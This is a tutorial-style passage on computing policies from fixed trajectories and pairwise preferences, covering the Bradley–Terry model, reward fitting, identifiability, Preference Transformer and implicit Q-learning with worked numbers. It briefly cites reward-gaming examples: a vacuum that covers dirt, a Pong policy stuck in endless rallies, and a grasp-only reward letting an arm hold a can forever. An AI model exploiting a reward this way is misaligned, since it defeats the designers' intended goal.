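# Computing a Policy from a Fixed Set of Trajectories and Pairwise Preferences

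## The data, the preference model and the goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence. Usually, a designer writes a reward function that scores every action, and the learner looks for behaviour with a high total score. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the designer's reward function with a collection of comparisons. In each comparison, a judge, usually a person, picks the better of two recorded stretches of behaviour. In the batch version, which many papers call offline, all the recordings and comparisons exist before learning begins, and the learner must use only these to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

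Researchers turned to comparisons because good reward functions are hard to write. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera shows no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people also find it easier to compare two clips consistently than to score each one. Researchers work from a fixed batch because live feedback from experts is expensive and trial and error on a physical machine can do damage.

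### States, actions and trajectories

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a can and put it in a bin. At each step the arm is in some state s, which includes its joint angles, how far the gripper is open and the can's position. The controller then sends the motors a command, the action a, and a new state follows. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

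One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H, where H is the number of steps. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return R of a trajectory is the sum of its H rewards. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and its value J(π) is the average return of the trajectories it would produce. Many papers reduce later rewards with a discount factor slightly below 1, which changes little in what follows. Preference learning assumes that the judge's preferences depend on the reward r, but the learner never observes r.

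Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, studied this case with a simulated arm. They took recorded attempts at lifting a block and moving a can, drew pairs of segments at random, and compared them by eye. They made 100 or 500 comparisons for each set of recordings, which took a person at most ten minutes per set.

### Two datasets

The learner usually receives two collections. One holds M pairs of trajectories or segments, each pair labelled to show which is preferred; some datasets also allow ties. The other holds N unlabelled trajectories and is usually much larger. A behaviour policy, or a mixture of several, produced the recorded trajectories. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) both state the problem in this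 form.

M is small because each label takes a judge's time. Many papers use the same human-labelled sets, which have 100 or 500 pairs of 100-step segments. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes making such a set by picking two trajectories at random from the recordings, cutting a random segment from each, and showing both to a person with written guidelines. Yang and colleagues call 2,000 pairs the standard number for benchmarks, where a program often replaces the judge. Recordings are easier to collect, and robotics groups now pool them on a large scale. The training set of *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot manipulation, has more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. The researchers made some of its comparisons by rule, without a judge, for example by playing a video backwards.

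The comparisons are the learner's only direct evidence about the goal. If a clip shows an arm dropping a can, the learner has no sign that the drop is a failure until someone prefers another clip to it. The unlabelled trajectories are evidence about how the environment behaves, such as which motor commands close the gripper and what happens to a can held too loosely. Wirth and colleagues observe that a trajectory is useful for this purpose even if no judge ever sees it. A failed attempt records the physics as well as a successful one, and comparisons make it usable as evidence about the goal too. *Robometer* notes that the alternative, labelling how far the task has progressed at each moment, is easy for an expert's run but ill-defined for a failed one.

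Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) combine the two kinds of evidence in an experiment in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They recorded a simulated point-like robot travelling between random places on a small grid. A person compared snippets of the recordings and favoured those that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. From a small number of comparisons, the learner produced a policy that orbits, although none of the trajectories was generated with orbiting as the goal.

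How much the comparisons matter depends on the recordings. Shin and colleagues also took common benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, which computes a policy from recorded transitions and their rewards, and replaced every reward with zero or with a constant. On many of them, the algorithms did at least as well as with the true rewards. The rewards mattered when the recordings were random or mixed several tasks. When all the recordings come from an expert, imitation is enough, and a judge's comparisons can add little. A good score on a benchmark where the rewards don't matter is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from preferences.

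### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from verdicts to rewards, a method needs an assumption about how a judge decides. Nearly all use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For two trajectories A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), it reads

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If clip A has a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2, the difference is 1 and the judge picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

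The formula uses only the difference between two returns, so adding the same amount to every return leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore can never determine the return of a single trajectory. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) account for this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by always measuring a policy against a reference. The scale of the reward is also uncertain. Some versions of the formula divide the returns by a "temperature", which is large for an erratic judge. Verdicts alone cannot show whether the judge is careful and the differences in return are small, or the judge is erratic and the differences are large. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

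The model makes several claims about the judge:

- A single number, the return, settles which clip is better, so that preferences never run in a circle.
- That number is a plain sum over steps. Every moment has equal weight, and the reward at each moment depends only on the current state and action.
- Mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in returns grows.

Real judges depart from all of these assumptions to some degree. Christiano and colleagues allowed for lapses of attention by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95.

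| Difference in returns | Bradley–Terry probability | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Large differences are hard to estimate precisely because the curve flattens. The probability rises by 23 percentage points as the difference goes from 0 to 1, but by less than half a point as it goes from 5 to 6, so it would take a great many verdicts to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 6. Theorists measure this flattening with a constant κ, which Kang and Oh define as one over the smallest slope of the curve within the range of possible differences. For the logistic curve, κ is about 5 if differences stay between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5.

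Kim and colleagues question the assumption that people judge a segment by the plain sum of its rewards. They argue that people react strongly to striking moments and that an early event in a clip can affect how a viewer rates a later one. They fitted a model in which the reward at each step may depend on everything before it in the segment, and in which some steps weigh more than others. On four sets of recordings of a simulated robot in a maze, policies scored an average of 20 when trained with a standard reward model, 49 with their model and 59 with the task's real reward. On the robot arm, the success rates were 73%, 75% and 79% respectively, so the plain sum did little harm there. The two models also used different neural networks, which may account for part of the gap in the mazes. Kim and colleagues also found that human judges often disagreed with scripted ones, which are programs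 that always prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Because scripted judges follow the plain-sum assumption by construction, results that rely on them are likely to favour methods that make the same assumption.

Even if a judge fits the preference model perfectly, we can't tell from their verdict on a 100-step segment which steps led to it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyzed the effect of this ambiguity when each trajectory has a single noisy score for its total return. Their upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one is larger by a factor of H than it would be with a reward at every step. No algorithm can avoid that factor in general, even in deterministic environments with only two actions. Their bound for comparisons depends on H in the same way.

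Preferences are also harder to interpret when the two clips start in different states. If one clip begins with the can already in the gripper and the other with the can on the floor, the judge may be reacting to the starting state rather than the actions. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this in practice. Christiano and colleagues reported good results even though their clips generally began in different states.

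### What the learner has to produce

Computing a policy means producing the function π, typically as the weights of a neural network, so that it can run without a judge. The measure of success is the policy's value under the hidden reward. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best policy's. Zhan and colleagues instead compare the result with any chosen target policy, because the best policy may do things that never appear in the recordings. Experimenters usually take a task whose reward they know, hide that reward from the learner, and then use it to score the final policy.

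Papers on offline learning differ in what they let the learner do. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three settings. In the first, the learner has only labelled pairs. In the second, it also has unlabelled trajectories. In the third, called active querying, the trajectories are fixed but the learner may choose pairs from them and request labels. The orbiting experiment used active querying. In a strict batch problem, the M labels are fixed too.

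Interactive methods have a safeguard that the batch setting lacks. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, people keep judging the policy's newest behaviour as it acts. When the researchers instead collected all the labels at the start and continued training only the policy, results were poor. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Its behaviour had drifted away from anything the early labels described, and there were no new labels to correct it.

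With fixed data, the remedy has to come from the method, and coverage limits what the method can do. Coverage is how well the recordings include the behaviour of the policy one hopes to learn. Suppose every recorded attempt carries the can slowly to the bin. A policy that throws the can might be faster, but no comparison includes a throw and no trajectory records where a thrown can lands. Any estimate of that policy's value is therefore a guess, and a learner that treats such guesses as accurate will favour policies whose value it overestimates. Good coverage does not require a complete example of the desired behaviour. The orbiting robot needed only recordings that passed through each part of the orbit in roughly the right direction.

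Yang and colleagues report a clear case of thin coverage. In their tests, a simulated point had to reach one of four corners. Their method had an average return of 927 for the top-left corner and 6 for the bottom-right. They attribute the low return mainly to how rarely the recordings visit the bottom-right region. Poor labels cannot be the whole explanation, because in a companion test, five methods that received true rewards instead of comparisons also did worse on that corner, scoring between 0.2 and 236, compared with 490 to 945 on the top-left.

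A language model answering a prompt is the case H = 1 when the whole answer counts as a single action. The prompt is the state. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, so the problem of unequal starting points does not arise, and there are no later states to predict. Coverage still matters, because the labels give information only about the kinds of answer that someone sampled and compared.

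### From interactive to fixed data

The early systems that Christiano and colleagues built on handled small continuous tasks, with four degrees of freedom and rewards that were linear in hand-written features. Most worked interactively, but the survey by Wirth and colleagues lists several from 2010 to 2015 that used only an initial set of preferences. The survey also describes a "batch setting", in which an algorithm passes once through the available trajectories and preferences and computes a policy offline.

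In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written features with deep neural networks. With 700 human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, their system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. For Atari games it needed 5,500 comparisons and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some of the games. In 2021 Shin and colleagues removed the environment by replaying recorded segments to a judge and training the policy with an offline algorithm. In 2023 Kim and colleagues ran this procedure on small sets of human labels that later papers reused. That same year, Zhan and colleagues proved that a learner using general reward models, such as neural networks, can match any target policy the data cover.

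Wirth and colleagues sorted the methods of their day by what they learn from the preferences: a policy, a model that predicts which action the judge would prefer, or a numerical utility function. For fixed data, the main routes are now these:

- Fit a reward function to the M comparisons, use it to score every step of the N unlabelled trajectories, and run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.
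- Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.
- Train the policy on the comparisons directly, with no reward function in between.
- Learn a general representation of the environment from the unlabelled trajectories, then use the comparisons to search it for the right behaviour.

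## Fitting a reward function to the comparisons

The first of these routes starts with a maximum likelihood fit, which picks the reward function under consideration that makes the judge's M recorded verdicts most probable. Cautious planning starts from the same fit. In 2025 Kang and Oh still used the same loss as Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

### The steps of the fit

Start with any reward function r̂, for example a neural network with random weights. Take one labelled pair of trajectories, A and B, and set y = 1 if the judge preferred A and y = 0 if the judge preferred B. Then:

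1. Compute r̂(s, a) at every step of A and add up the results to get a predicted return. Do the same for B.
2. Subtract the second return from the first. Call the difference z.
3. Apply the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability p that the judge prefers A.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded verdict.
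5. Average the loss over all pairs, compute its gradient with respect to the parameters of r̂, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The probability of all the verdicts together is the product of their separate probabilities, so a lower average loss means a higher likelihood. With natural logarithms, a model that always assigns a probability of 0.5 has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Assigning a probability of 0.99 to the wrong trajectory gives a loss of 4.6 for that comparison.

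The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the judge preferred A, the derivative is −0.3, and the update raises A's return and lowers B's. Each return is a sum of per-step rewards, so the derivative with respect to the reward at every step of A is also −0.3. In a 100-step segment, the step that impressed the judge therefore gets the same correction as the other 99. Identifying that step requires comparisons of many segments, some with it and some without.

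### Linear rewards and neural networks

Most of the theory concerns a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, r̂(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). For the robot arm, a feature might be the can's height or its distance from the bin. For language models, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) suggests removing the last layer of a pre-trained network and using the remaining network's output as φ. The weights θ then form a new last layer.

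Let x_i be the sum of the features along trajectory A of pair i, minus the sum along trajectory B. Then z = θ · x_i, and each pair reduces to a single vector of d numbers, however long the trajectories are. The loss, its gradient and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ [ y_i log σ(θ · x_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(θ · x_i)) ]

∇L(θ) = (1/M) Σ (σ(θ · x_i) − y_i) x_i

∇²L(θ) = (1/M) Σ σ(θ · x_i) (1 − σ(θ · x_i)) x_i x_iᵀ

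The Hessian describes how the loss curves. In any direction v, pair i contributes a positive number times (x_i · v)², so the curvature is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The problem is logistic regression without an intercept. No formula gives the minimum directly, so a computer has to approach it in steps, which takes time of order M log M according to *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025).

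With a neural network, z is a nonlinear function f(θ) of the weights, and the Hessian for one pair becomes

σ(f)(1 − σ(f)) ∇f ∇fᵀ + (σ(f) − y) ∇²f.

The added term can have either sign, so the loss can curve downwards. For example, take a tiny network whose reward is θ₁θ₂ times a single feature, and suppose the judge preferred the trajectory whose feature value was higher by 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce identical rewards and a loss of 0.31 each, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the loss is 0.69. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so a gradient-based fit that started there would never move.

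Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the true parameters still minimise the loss of a nonlinear model. However, gradient descent may converge to different parameters.

### Ten comparisons by hand

Suppose there is one feature, the number of cans in the bin, and ten pairs of trajectories that each differ by one can. The judge preferred the trajectory with more cans in eight of the pairs. If the trajectory with more cans is listed first in every pair, then x_i = 1 throughout, with y_i = 1 eight times and y_i = 0 twice. The gradient is then σ(θ) − 0.8, which is zero when σ(θ) = 0.8, so θ = log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. At this θ, the model's predicted probability that the judge prefers the trajectory with more cans equals the observed frequency.

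Gradient descent from θ = 0, with a step size of 4, gets there quickly:

| Update | Weight θ | Predicted probability | Average loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.300 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.769 | 0.503 | −0.031 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.790 | 0.501 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.797 | 0.500 | −0.003 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 |

The curvature at the minimum measures how precisely the data determine the weight. Each pair contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so ten pairs contribute 1.6, and the usual standard error is 1/√1.6, or about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.9. It includes zero, so an eight-to-two split doesn't quite rule out a judge who is indifferent to cans. With 800 out of 1,000, the weight would be the same and the standard error would be about 0.08.

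If all ten verdicts agree, the gradient becomes σ(θ) − 1, which is negative for every finite θ, so the average loss keeps falling as the weight grows. The loss is 0.007 at θ = 5 and 0.00005 at θ = 10. Zhu and colleagues keep the weight finite by requiring the length of θ to be at most some bound B, and the fitted weight is then B. Adding a penalty (λ/2)θ² to the loss also keeps the weight finite. The fitted weight is 1.63 with λ = 0.1 and 3.36 with λ = 0.01. With either method, the size of the weight depends more on the designer's choice of B or λ than on the judge's verdicts.

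This problem arises whenever a scripted judge supplies the labels, because it makes no mistakes. If the model can represent the task's true reward, multiplying that reward by larger and larger constants drives the loss toward zero. The scale of the fitted reward then depends on the bound, the penalty or when training stops. To keep policy training stable, Kim and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards using the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset.

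### Ties and wrong answers

To allow for ties, *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, replaces y and 1 − y in the loss with two numbers that add up to 1. A clear verdict for A is labelled (1, 0) and a tie (½, ½). If seven out of ten judges preferred A, the label could be (0.7, 0.3). For a tie, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − ½, so the update pushes the two returns towards each other. One tie is also enough to stop the weight from diverging. For example, nine agreeing verdicts and one tie give a weight of log 19, or about 2.94.

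The half-and-half label is only a convention, because the Bradley–Terry model gives no probability to a tie as an outcome. The label also doesn't distinguish a judge who finds two clips equally good from one who can't tell what is happening in either. A model with more possible answers can make such distinctions but is harder to fit. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies judges with four possible answers and proves that the likelihood is non-convex for every model that meets its requirements. A fit may then stop at a local optimum.

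The Bradley–Terry model already allows for mistakes when the returns are close. Careless answers do more damage when the returns are very different. If the model favors one trajectory by a margin of z = 10 and the labeler chose the other, the loss for that pair is about 10, as much as for 14 pairs in which the model gives both trajectories equal probability. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which gives p = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z) and limits the loss for any single pair to 3.0.

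In the example with eight verdicts out of ten, this assumption raises the weight from log 4 to log 5 (about 1.61), because carelessness now accounts for some of the disagreement. It does not help when all ten agree, since the loss still keeps falling as the weight grows. The loss is also no longer convex, even for a linear reward, because the loss for each pair now levels off at both ends, which a convex function can do only if it is constant.

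### What the comparisons leave open

Even unlimited comparisons would not fully determine the reward. A constant added to every return cancels in step 2. If all segments have the same length, so does a constant added to the reward at every step. That per-step constant can still affect the policy later if attempts at the task vary in length, because a positive constant favors longer attempts and a negative one favors shorter ones.

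In the linear model, any feature with the same total in both trajectories drops out of x_i. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant when each feature marks one action.

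The comparisons may also fail to show how a trajectory's return divides among its steps. Suppose one reward function gives the robot arm 1 for grasping the can, another gives it 1 for releasing the can over the bin, and every recorded attempt includes both events or neither. The two functions then agree on the return of every recorded trajectory. Each x_i is a multiple of (1, 1), so the loss is flat along the direction (1, −1) and the Hessian is zero in that direction. A policy trained on the grasping reward could hold the can forever without losing any return. A few comparisons between attempts where the arm only grasps the can and attempts where it does nothing would distinguish the two functions, but only if the recordings include both kinds of attempt.

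Other ambiguities of this kind are harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same result. Potential shaping meets this condition when the purpose is to find an optimal policy. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a trajectory, these additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If all trajectories begin at the same Φ and end where Φ is zero, every return changes by the same amount and no preference changes. As Skalse and colleagues note, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore can't show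 whether the arm earns its reward gradually on the way to the bin or all at once on arrival, but the optimal policies are the same in both cases.

Short segments give more information about individual steps than full trajectories do. Each comparison covers fewer steps, and because the segments start and end in different states, reward shaping would change some of the preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used full trajectories, accepting that this made credit assignment harder. The researchers suspect that this difficulty caused the noise in their results.

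They chose full trajectories because of evidence that people don't judge segments by summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested two models on 1,812 human preferences. One used the sum of rewards, and the other used regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The test loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models gave the person's actual choice a geometric mean probability of about 54% and 57%, so regret is the better predictor, but both leave a lot unexplained. Regret and summed reward rank two complete trajectories the same way if they begin in the same state and there are no chance events.

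Extra data can also help locate the important steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a small number of expert demonstrations to the preference pairs and identifies these steps by their similarity to the expert's states and actions. This works only for tasks that someone can demonstrate.

Learning how a return divides among steps is much easier if the return is assumed to be a sum. Ren and Xie show that when each trajectory has a single noisy score for its total and coverage is good, on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough for an ε-optimal policy. If the score is instead 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, which is about a billion for H = 30.

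### How precise the fit is

In the Hessian, each pair has a weight of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is the slope of the logistic curve. The constant κ, one over the smallest slope, therefore describes the pair that does least to fix θ. If no difference in returns exceeds D, then

κ = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

κ is about 22,000 for D = 10 and about 485 million for D = 20. Each additional unit of D multiplies κ by roughly 2.7. If feature vectors have length at most L and θ has length at most B, D can be as large as 2HLB, so κ can grow exponentially with the number of steps H.

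The standard error bound for the linear fit comes from Zhu and colleagues. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights θ*, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C κ √((d + log(1/δ)) / M),

where C is a fixed constant and Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the pairs. This form applies when the pairs cover all d directions. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues add a small λ to the diagonal of Σ and a term λB² under the square root.

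The left-hand side measures the typical error in the predicted difference in returns on the pairs that the judge compared, because the square of ‖v‖_Σ is the average of (x_i · v)². Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Errors in directions that the pairs hardly cover add little to this measure, so the bound can be small even when the reward is badly wrong for unfamiliar behaviour. Methods that plan with confidence sets address this problem.

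The proof starts from the fact that the fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of the true weights θ*. The curvature of the loss is at least Σ/κ, so weights far from θ* could have such a low loss only if the gradient at θ* were large. But that gradient is an average of M independent errors with mean zero, and its size is only about √(d/M). Dividing this size by the curvature produces the factor κ.

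The formula is far too pessimistic to use as a forecast. With d = 10, D = 5 and C = 1, and ignoring the log(1/δ) term, about 226,000 comparisons would be needed to reduce the typical error to 1, whereas the usual human-labelled sets have 100 or 500. Much of the excess comes from κ, which is calculated as if every pair had the flattest possible slope. Li and colleagues measure the error with a running estimate of the actual curvature, and their bound for a fixed dataset does not include κ as a separate factor.

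The theory is less complete for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound, but its term for the reward function's curvature does not shrink as M grows. Zhan and colleagues cover general classes of reward functions by replacing d with a measure of how many distinguishable preference models the class contains. For linear rewards, that measure is d times a logarithm. Their analysis assumes that the computer finds the best fit in the class, which is the hard part for a neural network.

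### Scoring single steps or whole sequences

Unlike the reward models described so far, Preference Transformer (Kim et al., 2023) takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others. A transformer processes the segment in order and produces a reward r̂_t for each step t. A second layer uses the entire segment to compute the weights w_t. The segment's score is the sum of w_t r̂_t over its steps. The fit then proceeds as before, applying the logistic function to the difference in scores and minimizing the cross-entropy loss.

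Some tasks need this flexibility. In a separate, interactive experiment, Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. A single frame doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned over, and the robot failed to learn the double backflip from a single-step reward. In the mazes, the weights spiked at moments such as when the robot turned towards the goal or fell onto its back.

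Kim and colleagues also tested a recurrent network whose rewards depend on history but are all weighted equally. The table gives average scores for policies trained using labels from people and from scripted judges.

| Reward model | Mazes, human | Mazes, scripted | Locomotion, human | Locomotion, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 20 | 26 | 62 | 80 |
| History, equal weights | 24 | 39 | 71 | 86 |
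| Preference Transformer | 49 | 50 | 84 | 80 |

With the task's own reward, the averages were 59 and 84. Preference Transformer's advantage is harder to interpret because it also scored almost twice as high as the single-step model in the mazes with scripted labels, where a better account of human judgement can't be the reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history yields a reward that is easier to learn from. In locomotion, Preference Transformer beat the single-step model only with human labels, which fits their original argument better, although scores on some of these tasks varied widely between runs.

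The extra flexibility requires more computation. A single-step network evaluates each step of a 100-step segment separately, so doubling the length doubles the work. Preference Transformer turns the same segment into 200 inputs, one for each state and each action, and its attention mechanism relates every input to all the earlier ones. That makes about 20,000 pairs of inputs, plus 10,000 pairs of steps in the weighting layer. Doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs, so a 1,000-step trajectory would involve about 3 million. Kim and colleagues limited the computation by using 100-step segments and a single transformer layer, and training on 1,000 comparisons took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Scoring the unlabelled recordings also takes more computation, because the network has to process the preceding 100 steps to score each step.

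Zhan and colleagues point out another difficulty: when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the best policy generally has to use the past as well as the current state. Kim and colleagues nevertheless trained policies that used only the current state. They took r̂_t as the reward and left out the weights w_t, so the policies maximised a somewhat different quantity from the one fitted to the preferences. When they gave the policy information about the past, the average score in the mazes fell from 49 to 38. They attributed the drop to the offline reinforcement learning algorithm, whose settings its designers had tuned for policies without memory.

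## Turning the fitted reward into a policy

A reward function fitted to a few hundred comparisons can score any state and action, including those in trajectories that no judge has watched. The standard pipeline uses it to turn the N unlabelled trajectories into an ordinary dataset for offline reinforcement learning. It splits each trajectory into transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and attaches the fitted reward r̂(s, a) to each transition. An existing offline algorithm then computes the policy without using the comparisons again.

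A few comparisons can therefore determine the rewards for a very large number of transitions. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) used 15 comparisons, ten of them chosen by the learner, to label a million transitions in one maze task. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Labelling takes one evaluation of the reward network per transition, which is much less computation than the roughly one million gradient updates that usually follow.

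Those updates need a special algorithm. Most methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r̂(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over every next action a′. Many of those actions appear nowhere in the recordings. The network overestimates the value of some of them, and the maximum tends to select those. With fixed data, no new experience corrects the error, and later updates carry it back to earlier states.

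### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an action outside the recordings. Their algorithm has become the usual second stage for preference learning. It trains one network for Q(s, a), one for the policy π, and one for V(s), which estimates the value of the best recorded action in state s.

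The algorithm can't find that best action by simple comparison, because a continuous state rarely occurs twice and usually comes with a single recorded action. It fits V by regression instead, so that similar states inform one another, and uses a lopsided squared error. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

L_V = average of w(u) u², where w(u) = τ if u > 0 and 1 − τ if u < 0.

The minimiser is called an expectile, and at τ = 0.5 it is the mean. A larger τ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes V towards the top of the range. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1.

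Suppose half the actions recorded around some state have a Q-value of 10 and the other half 0. Then V is 5 at τ = 0.5, 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9. If only one action in ten has a Q-value of 10, V is 1.0, 2.1 and 5.0 at the same settings. τ therefore needs to be high when good actions are rare, although the regression becomes harder to solve as τ rises.

The fitted reward enters in the regression for Q:

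L_Q = average of (r̂(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))².

This is a plain squared error, so it averages over the states that might follow an action. Kostrikov and colleagues kept the two regressions separate for this reason. If the robot arm flings the can and it lands in the bin by luck, a lopsided loss applied directly to the outcomes would treat flinging as a good action.

The policy comes from weighted imitation. The algorithm maximises

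average of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) log π(a | s)

over the recorded states and actions. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. With β = 0 every recorded action has equal weight and the policy simply copies the recordings. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest advantage.

In practice, the algorithm trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. It computes V and the imitation weights from a slowly updated copy of these networks. Kostrikov and colleagues capped the imitation weights at 100. They used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for simulated walking and running, and τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for mazes. The method has changed little since. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same three components, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical τ.

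### One transition through the updates

In one transition, the arm closes its gripper on the can. Let γ = 0.99, τ = 0.7 and β = 3, and suppose the current estimates are Q(s, a) = 4.2, V(s) = 4.0 and V(s′) = 4.0. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat these estimates as entries in a table, use a single Q without the delayed copy, and take gradient steps of size 0.1.

1. The reward model gives the transition r̂ = 0.5.
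2. For V, u = 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2. This is positive, so its weight is 0.7, and V(s) rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 to 4.028. Had Q been 3.8, the weight would have been 0.3 and V would have fallen by only 0.012.
3. For Q, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 4.46. Q(s, a) rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.26 to 4.252.
4. For the policy, the advantage is now 0.224, so the weight is exp(3 × 0.224), or about 2.0. The policy imitates this action twice as strongly as one with zero advantage.

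If the reward model had overestimated this step and given it 1.5, the target would be 5.46, and the weight after one round would be 3.6. If Q reached its target while V(s) stayed at 4.0, the weight would be about 4 with the original reward and 80 with the overestimate, so an error of 1 in the reward would multiply the weight by e³, or about 20. In practice, V(s) would also rise, which would pass part of the error back to the transitions that lead to s.

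The scale of the reward doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect the imitation weights. Doubling every reward doubles Q − V, which has the same effect on the weights as doubling β. Comparisons determine the scale only loosely, so researchers usually normalise the fitted rewards first. Even with ordinary rewards, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that leaving out normalisation cut implicit Q-learning's total score by 17%.

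### What the algorithm gains by joining trajectories

Implicit Q-learning can do better than any single recording because V(s′) depends on all the recorded actions near s′, whichever trajectory they came from. If one recording shows the arm grasping the can well and then dropping it, and another shows a clumsy grasp followed by a good release, the algorithm can combine the good grasp with the good release, which researchers call stitching.

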